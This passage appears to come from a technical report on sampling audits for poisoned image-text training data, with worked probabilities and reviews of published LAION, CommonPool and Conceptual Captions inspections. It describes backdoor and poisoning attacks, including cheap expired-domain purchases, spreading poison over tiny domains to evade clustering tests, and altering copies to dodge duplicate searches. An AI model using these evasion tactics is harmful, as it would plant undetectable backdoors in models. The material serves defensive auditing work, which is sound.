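An attacker who buys an expired domain gains control of every image on it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M would cost $60, assuming the attacker starts with the domains that offer the most images per dollar. If a domain costs about $10, $60 buys six of the dataset's 5.6 million domains. The 40,000 poisoned pairs in the running example would then be on six domains, about 6,700 per domain.

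Poisoned pairs also tend to share a subject. Because the published captions are fixed, Carlini and colleagues looked for captions in LAION-400M that already suited their attack and replaced the matching images. Pairs chosen this way can have captions about the same thing even if they are on unrelated websites.

Copying also creates clusters. In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 700 million images, a third of that dataset, are near-duplicates. They checked a random 100,000 of the images their method had marked as duplicates and found that it had marked about 91% of them correctly. One picture appeared more than 5,000 times.

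Captions repeat even more often. *What's In My Big Data?* reports that 54% of the captions in LAION-2B-en have at least one exact copy, and that "Front Cover" alone appears about a million times. The rate of repetition varies widely between datasets. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that repeated captions account for only 5% of the pairs in the English part of WIT, which comes from Wikipedia, although this was after removing duplicate images.

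Domains differ greatly in size. The images in *OmniCorpus* (2024), a dataset of web pages with their pictures, come from 14 million domains. The mean is 615 images per domain, but the median is six. Blogspot and WordPress together host over 10% of the images.

A domain name isn't always the right cluster, though. The largest host in LAION-2B-en, cdn.shopify.com, supplies about 6% of the pairs, but it serves pictures for many separate online shops, and a dishonest shopkeeper can't alter the other shops' images. Each cluster should group the pairs whose images are under the same party's control, as closely as the records allow. That can mean splitting a large host by customer or combining several domains with the same owner.

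### Random samples of pairs are unaffected

Many people believe clustered poison is harder to find with a random sample. According to the IPPC standard for pest inspections, aggregation "will always lower the likelihood of finding an infestation". *Inferring fruit infestation prevalence* states that the usual sample of 600 fruit has a 95% chance of detecting a 0.5% infestation if the consignment is "well mixed".

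Clustering doesn't change the probability that a simple random sample contains a poisoned pair. Every possible set of 30,000 pairs is equally likely to be drawn, and moving the poisoned pairs from thousands of domains onto one changes which sets contain poison, but not how many do. The hypergeometric formula therefore depends only on the dataset size *N*, the number of poisoned pairs *D* and the sample size *n*.

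Japan made the same point before the standard was adopted, in remarks collected in IPPC's *Comments on draft standards* (2008). It asked for the section "Pests distributed randomly in the lot" to be renamed, because the formula there works for any arrangement of pests if the inspector draws units at random. The final standard calls that section "Pests distribution unknown in the lot", but the next section still contains the incorrect sentence about aggregation.

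The warning is correct for inspectors who pick a few boxes at random and check all the fruit inside, because they have randomly sampled boxes rather than individual fruit. The standard says this method is often the most practical.

### Drawing whole domains

The running example averages about 71 pairs per domain, so 420 random domains contain about 30,000 pairs. The table compares inspecting all the pairs in those domains with inspecting 30,000 random pairs. The last column shows an audit of 3,000 random domains, or about 214,000 pairs.

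| Where the 40,000 poisoned pairs are | 30,000 random pairs | All pairs on 420 random domains | All pairs on 3,000 random domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on each of 40,000 domains | 95% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| About 71 on each of 560 domains | 95% | 4% | 26% |
| About 6,700 on each of six domains | 95% | 0.05% | 0.3% |

In the last row, the auditor inspects seven times as many pairs but has only a 0.3% chance of finding poison, instead of 95%. The auditor would have to sample 2.2 million domains, or 39% of them, to reach 95%. Sampling whole shards causes the same problem when the data have not been shuffled.

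If the audit must go domain by domain, it is usually better to draw domains with *probability proportional to size*, which is easily done by drawing a random pair and taking its domain. A domain with 6,700 pairs is then about 93 times as likely to be drawn as one with 71, and 3,000 draws have a 26% chance of reaching at least one of the six poisoned domains.

That 26% depends only on the total number of pairs in the poisoned domains, so it would be the same if the poison filled 4,000 domains with ten pairs each. Giving every domain an equal chance of being sampled would then raise the detection probability to 88%, but the attacker would have to buy 4,000 domains instead of six.

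Drawing hosts in proportion to their size selects the largest ones repeatedly. If the running example resembles LAION-2B-en, about 180 of the 3,000 draws will select Shopify's image server, which would hold some 24 million pairs. That is too many to inspect, so the auditor should check a fixed number of random pairs each time a host is drawn. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimate of *D* is then *N* times the share of checked pairs that are poisoned, averaged over all draws.

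For a given number of inspections, making more draws and inspecting fewer pairs per draw makes detection more likely. Drawing 30,000 times and inspecting one pair each time gives a random sample of pairs and a 95% chance of detection. Drawing 300 times and inspecting 100 pairs each time requires the same number of inspections but has only a 3% chance of reaching any of the six domains. Inspecting many pairs per domain makes sense only if the first pair takes far more work than the rest, for example because someone has to research the domain's ownership by hand.

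### The design effect

The *design effect* measures how much precision an estimate loses through clustering. It is the variance of the estimate divided by the variance it would have with a simple random sample of the same size.

To derive it, count each poisoned pair as 1 and each clean pair as 0. If the poisoning rate is *p*, a single pair has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), or *V* for short. Let *r* be the correlation between two pairs from the same domain, so that their covariance is *rV*. The total for *m* pairs from one domain has a variance of

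mV + m(m − 1)rV

The first term is the variance of the *m* pairs taken separately. The second adds the covariance for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ways of choosing one pair and then a different one. For *m* independent pairs the variance would be *mV*, and dividing by that gives

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

If the auditor draws the domains independently and takes *m* pairs from each, the ratio is the same for the whole sample.

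When *r* is 0, pairs from the same domain are no more alike than any others, and when it is 1, every domain is either entirely poisoned or entirely clean. When poison is rare, *r* is very nearly the chance that a second pair from a domain is poisoned if the first one is.

With 100 pairs from each of 300 domains and an *r* of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5. The 30,000 pairs then give as much information about the poisoning rate as 594 random pairs. Even a weak correlation matters when *m* is large. An *r* of only 0.01 cuts the effective size of the same sample by about half.

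### How clustering changes the meaning of a clean sample

The design effect describes the precision of an estimate, but the chance of finding no poisoned pairs also depends on how the poisoning rate varies between domains. The usual model is the *beta-binomial*, in which each domain has its own poisoning rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean *p*, and each pair on that domain is poisoned independently at that rate.

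Toxicologists developed the beta-binomial model for animal experiments in which littermates tend to respond alike. *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020) calls it the gold standard for clustered yes-or-no data over most of the previous 40 years. *Modeling Bounded Count Environmental Data Using a Contaminated Beta-Binomial Regression Model* (2025) explains that it makes extreme counts more likely than the binomial does. In an audit, the extremes are domains with no poisoned pairs and domains full of them.

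Under this model, the chance that *m* pairs from one domain are all clean is the product of

1 − p(1 − r)/(1 − r + jr)

for every *j* from 0 to *m* − 1, where *j* is the number of clean pairs the auditor has already seen on that domain. If *r* is 0.5, the fraction simplifies to *p*/(1 + *j*). After one clean pair, the next is half as likely to be poisoned as the first was, and after 99 clean pairs it is a hundredth as likely. For detection, 100 pairs from one domain are therefore worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2 random pairs.

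The table applies this to 300 domains drawn in proportion to size, with 100 pairs inspected on each. The last column is the 95% upper limit on *D* if all 30,000 pairs are clean.

| Correlation *r* | Design effect | Equivalent random pairs for estimating *D* | Chance of detecting 40,000 poisoned pairs | Upper limit on *D* after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30,000 | 95% | 40,000 |
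| 0.01 | 2 | 15,100 | 88% | 58,000 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 2,750 | 50% | 174,000 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 594 | 14% | 770,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 3% | 4 million |

After a clean sample, the auditor can't tell which row applies. Estimating *r* requires checking whether poisoned pairs tend to come from the same domains, and the sample contains none. The auditor therefore has to assume a value of *r*, and the upper limit could be anywhere from 40,000 to 4 million depending on that assumption.

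The IPPC standard has this problem too. It recommends the beta-binomial for aggregated pests but states that the degree of aggregation is generally not known. Japan and the United States had both asked for the method to be removed from the draft for that reason.

Ordinary changes in the data are a poor guide to *r* because they are spread far more widely across the web than poison from a few purchased domains would be. By April 2022, about 73% of the domains in LAION-400M had at least one changed image.

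The cautious assumption is that *r* equals 1, which treats each domain as a single observation. Inspecting one pair per draw is better because *m* then equals 1, which makes the design effect 1 for any value of *r*. The upper limit is then 40,000.

### When a detector misses the whole attack

A detector's mistakes can be correlated even when pairs are drawn at random. If all the poisoned pairs carry the same faint trigger, an inspector who can't see it in one pair will probably miss it in the others. The earlier formulas for imperfect detectors don't account for this, because they assume that each poisoned pair is missed independently of the others.

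For example, a full inspection with a sensitivity of 50% has an 87.5% chance of catching at least one of three poisoned pairs if detections are independent, as calculated earlier. That chance drops to 50% if the detector catches either all three or none.

*VL-Dedup* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains an example of a shared miss from a related task, recognising copies of the same image. One classifier in the paper used only image features. Its F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false matches, was 0.9997 out of 1 on the original test data but 0 on strongly edited versions of the test images.

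A simple model of shared misses uses *w*, the chance that the method works on the attack at all. If it works, it has a sensitivity of *Se*, and otherwise it misses everything. The detection probability is then

w × [1 − (1 − Se × n/N)^D]

The part in brackets can't exceed 1, so the detection probability can't exceed *w*, however many pairs the auditor inspects. The table compares two detectors that both catch 80% of poisoned pairs on average. The first catches a random 80% of the poisoned pairs in every attack, while the second catches all of them in 80% of attacks and none in the rest.

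| Pairs inspected, *D* = 40,000 | Misses are independent | Misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 91% | 76% |
| 46,000 | 97% | 79% |
| 1.2 million | over 99.99% | 80% |

When misses are shared, an audit with 30,000 inspections fails to find the poison 24% of the time. The blind spot causes five out of six of those failures, and a larger sample would not fix it.

A clean sample alone gives no information about *w*, because a detector that can't identify the attack produces the same result as a dataset without one. *Directional Gaussian hypergeometric beta distributions and their uses in contaminated binary sampling* (2025) describes the general problem. When the data depend on the product of two unknown rates, such as the poisoning rate and the sensitivity, neither can be determined from the data unless the other is known independently.

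Tests with planted pairs can't determine *w* for a new kind of attack, so the auditor has to use judgment to estimate it. An auditor who estimates it at 80% shouldn't claim a 95% detection probability for attacks in general.

Adding a method that uses different evidence is the best way to increase the share of attacks that can be detected. If one method works on 80% of attacks and another on 70%, and their failures are unrelated, at least one of them works on 94%. Adding a second inspector who looks at the same thumbnails would help much less, because both inspectors would tend to miss the same things.

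### From one crawl to the next

An audit covers only the frozen list, but developers may be tempted to apply its result to next year's crawl of the same websites because they think 30,000 clean pairs show that the source is safe.

For that purpose, the 30,000 pairs are not 30,000 separate pieces of evidence, because somebody could buy six domains between the two crawls and poison 40,000 pairs at once. The developer needs to know how often a crawl contains an attack, and a single crawl is one observation of that, even if the auditor inspects every pair in it.

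With only one clean crawl (*n* = 1), the formula for a clean sample gives a 95% upper limit of 95% on the share of crawls that contain an attack. After ten clean crawls, the limit is still 26%, assuming that the audits were perfect and that attacks on different crawls are unrelated. Attackers also change their methods, so the real uncertainty is greater.

### Using clusters to find poison

Clustering can help an auditor who examines pairs in groups rather than one at a time. Suppose a weak detector flags 5% of poisoned pairs and 1% of clean ones. In a full scan of the running example, it would flag about 4 million pairs, only 2,000 of them poisoned. But in a domain whose 6,700 pairs were all poisoned, it would flag about 335, whereas a clean domain of that size should have about 67 flagged pairs and would rarely have more than 90.

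The *hypergeometric test* expresses this comparison as the probability that a domain would receive at least as many flags as it did if the flagged pairs were drawn at random from the whole dataset. In *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) apply the same test to examples for training language models to follow instructions. They look for suppliers whose examples an automatic selector picks more often than expected by chance.

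The auditor has to correct for the number of domains tested. At the usual 5% threshold, up to 280,000 of the 5.6 million domains would look suspicious by chance. Dividing the 5% by the number of domains keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it lowers the threshold for each domain to about 1 in 112 million. A domain with 100 pairs then needs 11 flags to look suspicious, compared with the one expected by chance. A detector that catches 20% of the poison would nearly always raise at least 11 flags on a fully poisoned domain.

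The test can miss very small domains. If a domain has four pairs and all four are flagged, the probability is 1 in 100 million, which falls just short of the threshold. An attacker could exploit this by spreading 40,000 poisoned pairs over 10,000 tiny domains. At $10 each, though, the domains would cost $100,000 instead of $60.

False alarms also cluster, which is the greater difficulty. A shop that gives every product photo the same caption, or a dead website that returns the same placeholder for every image, could easily produce hundreds of flags. A significant result shows that a domain is unusual but does not establish that somebody attacked it. The test is most useful for deciding which domains to inspect first, and checking a few random pairs from each will usually be enough to rule out the harmless explanations.

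Searching for repeated images can save even more work. In one slice of LAION-2B, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) found about 50 groups of at least 250 nearly identical images each, about 45,000 images in total. An inspector could look at one image from every group in a total of about four minutes. The search is also practical, since Webster and colleagues went through all of LAION-2B in several days on a machine with 32 GB of memory.

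Inspecting one image per group is safe only if the images are grouped correctly. Programs often build groups by chaining matches, so if A matches B and B matches C, all three are grouped together. One wrong match can then merge two unrelated groups. Liu and colleagues tested a classifier that made no false matches among the labelled test pairs, but chaining its matches produced a group of 33,362 records that included different scenes. Limiting the size of each group cut the number of wrongly joined pairs in their test from 7.7 million to 385. An auditor should also limit group size and inspect several images from each group, including those least like the rest.

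Most large groups, such as logos, product photos and book covers, will not be the work of an attacker, although the repeated birthday cake in Conceptual Captions shows that even accidental repetition can create a backdoor. An attacker can also crop or recolour each copy until the images no longer match. Captions are harder to disguise for an attacker who has only bought a domain, so grouping the pairs by caption as well is worthwhile. If the auditor finds a poisoned pair in any of these groups, they can use adaptive cluster sampling to trace the rest.

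## What published audits of image-text datasets could have found

Nobody appears to have published an audit that drew a random sample of an image-text dataset specifically to look for poison. The closest examples are four inspections with other designs or aims. One looked for signs of real attacks, one ran a backdoor detector over a public dataset, one looked for personal data, and one looked for illegal images. None of the researchers calculated how much poison they could have detected, so the detection probabilities below were calculated by applying the earlier formulas to the pairs and domains they examined.

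### Searching for hijacked domains

Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy expired domains cheaply, then checked whether anyone had already done so. They looked for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now returned different images.

For Conceptual Captions, the researchers had the original image files and checked every domain with more than ten images. Comparing images by similarity turned up one domain that fitted the pattern. It belonged to a squatter, someone who buys lapsed names to resell them, and returned an advertisement for every image request. Comparing hashes turned up two more domains. Both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and re-encoded the images.

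Carlini and colleagues found no domain in LAION-400M that fitted the pattern of a poisoning attack, although 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image by August 2022. They also reviewed a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. Many still belonged to their original owners, others were for sale, and none looked malicious. They concluded that they had no evidence of such an attack, which does not rule one out.

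If an audit had reviewed 3,000 randomly drawn domains and found none malicious, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on malicious domains at 0.1% of the total, or 5,600. The table shows the probability that such a sample would include at least one malicious domain.

| Malicious domains in LAION-400M | Chance that 3,000 random domains include one |
|---|---|
| 6 (about $60, enough for 40,000 images) | 0.3% |
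| 100 (about $1,000) | 5% |
| 1,000 | 41% |
| 5,600 | 95% |

The second row roughly matches the experiment in which Carlini and colleagues poisoned 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset. A random review of this size would therefore have missed an attack like theirs about 19 times out of 20.

The real review was only partly random. If it covered 3,000 domains and 700 of them were the most heavily changed, only 2,300 were chosen at random, and the upper limit rises to about 7,300 domains. But the review was certain to include any attacker's domain in the top 700. It's hard to say whether a bought domain would rank that high. One with 6,700 changed images might, but there were 183 million changed images in all, so up to 27,000 domains could have had that many.

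The description doesn't make clear whether they looked up the ownership of all 4.2 million domains with changed images or only of the few thousand they reviewed. If they looked up all of them, the search was a full scan, and what it could find depended much less on sample size than on the kinds of attack it could recognise. It would miss a hacked website, because the owner stays the same, and any image that was already poisoned at release. In Conceptual Captions it would also miss small domains. Carlini and Terzis got a working backdoor half the time with about 300 poisoned pairs, and an attacker could have spread that many over 30 domains with ten images each for around $300.

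The search also covered only the copies that the researchers downloaded. To find out how often other people download these datasets, they bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests for a year. They counted at least ten full downloads of LAION-400M a month and 29 of Conceptual Captions. Somebody who served poisoned images for a few weeks between the April and August snapshots could have put them into several of those copies without the images appearing in either snapshot.

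### Counting personal data in a random sample

The privacy audit by Hong and colleagues is the closest of the four to the random-sampling designs. They examined CommonPool's official small version, which contains 12.8 million randomly selected pairs, or 0.1% of the full dataset.

People can't read 12.8 million pairs, so programs picked out candidates for people to check. To find résumés, for example, a text-recognition program extracted the words in every image, and a search for terms such as "curriculum vitae" returned 3,770 pairs. Of the 3,634 whose images were still available, the researchers kept 805 that showed a legible document and not an obvious fake, then looked for each person online. They counted only the 168 résumés that matched a public profile or news article on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year.

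Multiplying by 1,000 gives 168,000 résumés in CommonPool, and Hong and colleagues report a 95% interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The interval is a little wider than usual because they adjusted for making several estimates at once. They call the result a lower bound because the keyword search can't find every résumé. In their test on 100 images, the text-recognition program found only 68% of the words.

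For faces, the auditors used a smaller sample of 100,000 random pairs. They ran a second face detector on these and checked by hand the 1,445 images where it found a face but CommonPool's own detector had not. They found human faces in 854 of those images and estimated that CommonPool contains 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces.

They concluded that a sample of this size gives useful intervals even when it contains only hundreds of cases. That is right for résumés and faces, which number in the hundreds of thousands or millions, but poison could be far rarer. The table assumes the researchers had looked for poison in the same 12.8 million pairs and recognised every poisoned pair. The last column allows for the 21.4% of links that no longer worked, assuming poisoned pairs are no more likely to be missing than others.

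| Poisoned pairs in CommonPool | Chance of finding one, all images available | Chance with 21.4% missing |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 22% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 54% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 91% |
| 40,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Even with perfect detection, CommonPool would have to contain about 3,000 poisoned pairs for the sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one, or about 3,800 after accounting for the missing images. For the 100,000 pairs in the face study to have the same chance, there would have to be about 380,000 poisoned pairs.

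Perfect detection is also a very generous assumption here. If CommonPool held 3,000 poisoned pairs, the sample would contain three on average. A detector with 99% specificity would flag those three along with 128,000 clean pairs. One person could check them all in about a month. Checking by hand might catch captions that plainly don't match their images, but it would not catch a hidden trigger that only a model trained on the data can expose, because three examples are probably too few for the model to learn it. The sample would contain about 300 poisoned pairs only if CommonPool held about 300,000.

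So this audit gives good evidence about common kinds of content and could have caught a large, crude attack on CommonPool. A similar sample would give much stronger evidence about a smaller dataset. In the running example, 12.8 million random pairs would be 3.2% of the data and have a 99.97% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned pairs.

### The birthday cake in Conceptual Captions

Huang and colleagues ran an outlier detector over all 2.3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions that they could still download, not just a sample. The top-ranked images led them to the 798 birthday-cake pictures, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon".

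Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from their own model that worked on 92% of test images, and one from a public model trained on the larger Conceptual 12M that worked on 99%. They take these results as confirmation of an unintentional backdoor. The success rates alone are not quite conclusive, since the optimisation method used to reconstruct triggers can sometimes find a pattern that fools a model with no backdoor. Together with the 798 copies, though, the success rates make an unintentional backdoor a convincing explanation.

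An inspector reading pairs one at a time would almost certainly have missed the poisoning, because a single cake with an accurate caption looks harmless. A random sample of 30,000 of the 2.3 million pairs is easily large enough, since it would contain about ten of the cakes. But at five seconds per pair, the inspector would see one roughly every four hours. If several people shared the work, some might see only one or two.

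A program that compares the sampled images with one another would notice the repetition at once. These are the sample sizes needed for a 95% chance of drawing a given number of copies:

| Copies of the cake in the sample | Pairs to draw from 2.3 million |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 8,600 |
| At least 2 | 13,600 |
| At least 3 | 18,100 |
| At least 5 | 26,300 |

An auditor needs at least two copies in the sample to notice a repeat, and drawing two takes about 58% more pairs than drawing one. This small increase is worthwhile because a repeat provides evidence that no single pair contains. An auditor who is already inspecting 30,000 pairs should therefore always check them for repeats.

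The comparison works much less well on a sample from a larger dataset. If the running example contained 798 copies of one picture, a sample of 30,000 pairs would have a 0.2% chance of including at least two of them, and the auditor would need about 2.4 million pairs for a 95% chance. At that size it's easier to search the whole dataset for duplicates, as Webster and colleagues did with LAION-2B.

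The outlier detector used random batches of about 2,000 pairs, which contain only 0.7 cake pictures on average. Each cake picture therefore looked isolated, so the detector could find one even though it had hundreds of near-copies.

The same scan could have exposed a deliberate attack if somebody had read far enough down the ranking. In a dataset of 2.3 million pairs, 230 of them poisoned, a closely related score set to catch 95% of patch poison would list about 6,000 pairs. One in 27 of these would be poisoned, and a person could read the whole list in a day. For clean-label poison, the equivalent list would have about 260,000 pairs, one in 170 of them poisoned. A random sample of 500 from that list would have a 95% chance of including a poisoned pair, but the inspector would still have to notice the trigger.

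This inspection was probably a better way to find a patch backdoor of the usual size than any practical random sample. It provides little evidence about targeted poisoning with three pairs, since the tests used 230 pairs. It also couldn't cover the roughly one million pairs that had already disappeared from the web.

### Searching for images already known to be illegal

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, used a completely different design to search LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material, combining two kinds of hash matching with neighbour searches and machine-learning classifiers. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, the search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts validated 1,008.

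In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed the Stanford researcher Thiel about how he searched LAION's data for abuse images. The search began with a tip from outsiders, but their sample of links produced no matches. Thiel then used keywords and the "unsafe" score LAION had given each image to select the pairs most likely to be illegal. He sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images even after small changes, so his team never had to download the images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches.

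The audit then searched for images similar to each confirmed match. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the figures for one segment of the dataset. The first 27 matches led to 2,773 similar images, of which 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA recognised 88 of those. The 88 included only 43 distinct images, some of which appeared up to eight times.

Searching for images that resemble known abuse material is an efficient way to find more cases. About 4.5% of the similar images were matches, while the 1,008 validated cases amount to one in 5.8 million pairs across LAION-5B. But the 4.5% applies only to those similar images. Applying it to the whole dataset would give more than 260 million illegal images, which is absurd. To estimate a rate, the auditor has to know each pair's chance of selection, and nobody can calculate that for pairs chosen by keyword,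 score and resemblance to earlier finds.

The total is a lower bound because the search could miss cases. PhotoDNA detects only images already reported, the neighbour search can't find images that resemble none of the earlier finds, and about 30% of the links the team checked were dead. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30% higher, and that his gut feeling was that it was two to five times what he had found.

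LAION later compared hashes of the dataset's images and links with 16.2 million hashes from child-protection organisations and additional hashes from the Stanford search. It removed 2,236 links and called that number a strict upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead. The bound applies only to material that those organisations already knew about. The image hashes also had to match exactly, so the check could miss a resized copy of a known image. This upper bound is compatible with Thiel's lower bound, which is a minimum for all illegal images, because it limits only the number of live links to known images.

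The overlap between the lists allows a rough estimate of how many cases they both missed. Hashes from the Stanford search matched 1,714 links, those from the Canadian centre matched 1,129, and those from a British organisation matched 18. Together they matched 2,236 different links, so roughly 600 were on more than one list. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate animal populations. If the Stanford list contains about 55% of the Canadian matches, it may contain about 55% of all cases, which would make the total around 3,100. This method assumes that the two lists are independent, but the Canadian centre had checked the Stanford matches. Images known to one group were therefore more likely to be known to the other, which makes 3,100 too low.

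A random sample would have given an unbiased estimate of the rate but required much more checking. The table is based on the 1,008 validated cases, PhotoDNA's default limit of five links a second, and the assumption that the service recognises every case.

| Aim | Links to check | Time at five a second |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one | 17 million | 40 days |
| About 100 finds, for an estimate to within 20% | 580 million | 3.7 years |
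| Every link in LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | 37 years |

Thiel worked with hundreds of thousands of images. A random sample of 500,000 would have had only about an 8% chance of including any of the 1,008, so a targeted search was the right way to show that the material was there.

A stratified sample could have combined some of the advantages of both. LAION reports that nearly all the matches had an unsafe score above 0.95, and that about 176 million pairs score above 0.45. If all 1,008 cases were among those 176 million pairs, a random sample of about 520,000 of them would have had a 95% chance of including at least one case. Checking the sample at five links a second would have taken 29 hours. It would also have supported a claim about the rate in that stratum, but not in the other 97% of the dataset.

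Auditors looking for poison can copy the neighbour search, but they would need another way to find the first poisoned image because there is no list of hashes for known poisoned images.

### Tracing real poison in 2026

When Carlini and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. There is now direct evidence of deliberately misleading material in training data, but it comes from text and code.

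In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against companies that scrape their websites. These included Poison Fountain, which feeds crawlers text and code with deliberate errors, and two *tarpits*, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its time. The researchers chose three web addresses where Reddit users had said such tools were running. They then searched for the tools' output in Common Crawl, the archive from which LAION and CommonPool took their links, and found 564 distinct documents. One tarpit page had also reached FineWeb, a published dataset for training language models.

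Like the search of LAION-5B, this gives a minimum count but not a rate, because the researchers looked only for output from addresses they already knew. Random sampling would have been an impractical way to find the page in FineWeb, because a sample has to cover 95% of the dataset to have a 95% chance of including one particular page.

Ordinary data cleaning may not remove such material. Zhang and colleagues ran samples of Poison Fountain's code through a public cleaning pipeline. Two thirds of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, but 93.6% of all the samples passed, compared with 95.0% of real code. Only 16.4% of the tarpit text passed a similar test, but adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised this to 91.9%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces a method for measuring whether text that an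 attacker plants in places such as public discussion pages would survive crawling and filtering.

No comparable study seems to have traced poisoned images, although the tools for making them are widespread. The best known is Nightshade, which alters a picture so that image generators trained on it learn the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues report that people downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days, and cite a finding that fewer than 100 such images can corrupt Stable Diffusion XL's response to a prompt. The search for hijacked domains would not find these pictures, because artists post them on sites they already control, often before any crawler has reached the original.

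An auditor could prepare for Nightshade better than for most poisons because the tool is available. The auditor can use it to make the planted pairs and measure sensitivity to Nightshade specifically. A random sample of the training copy, sized for that sensitivity, would then support a claim about Nightshade that none of the published audits can support.
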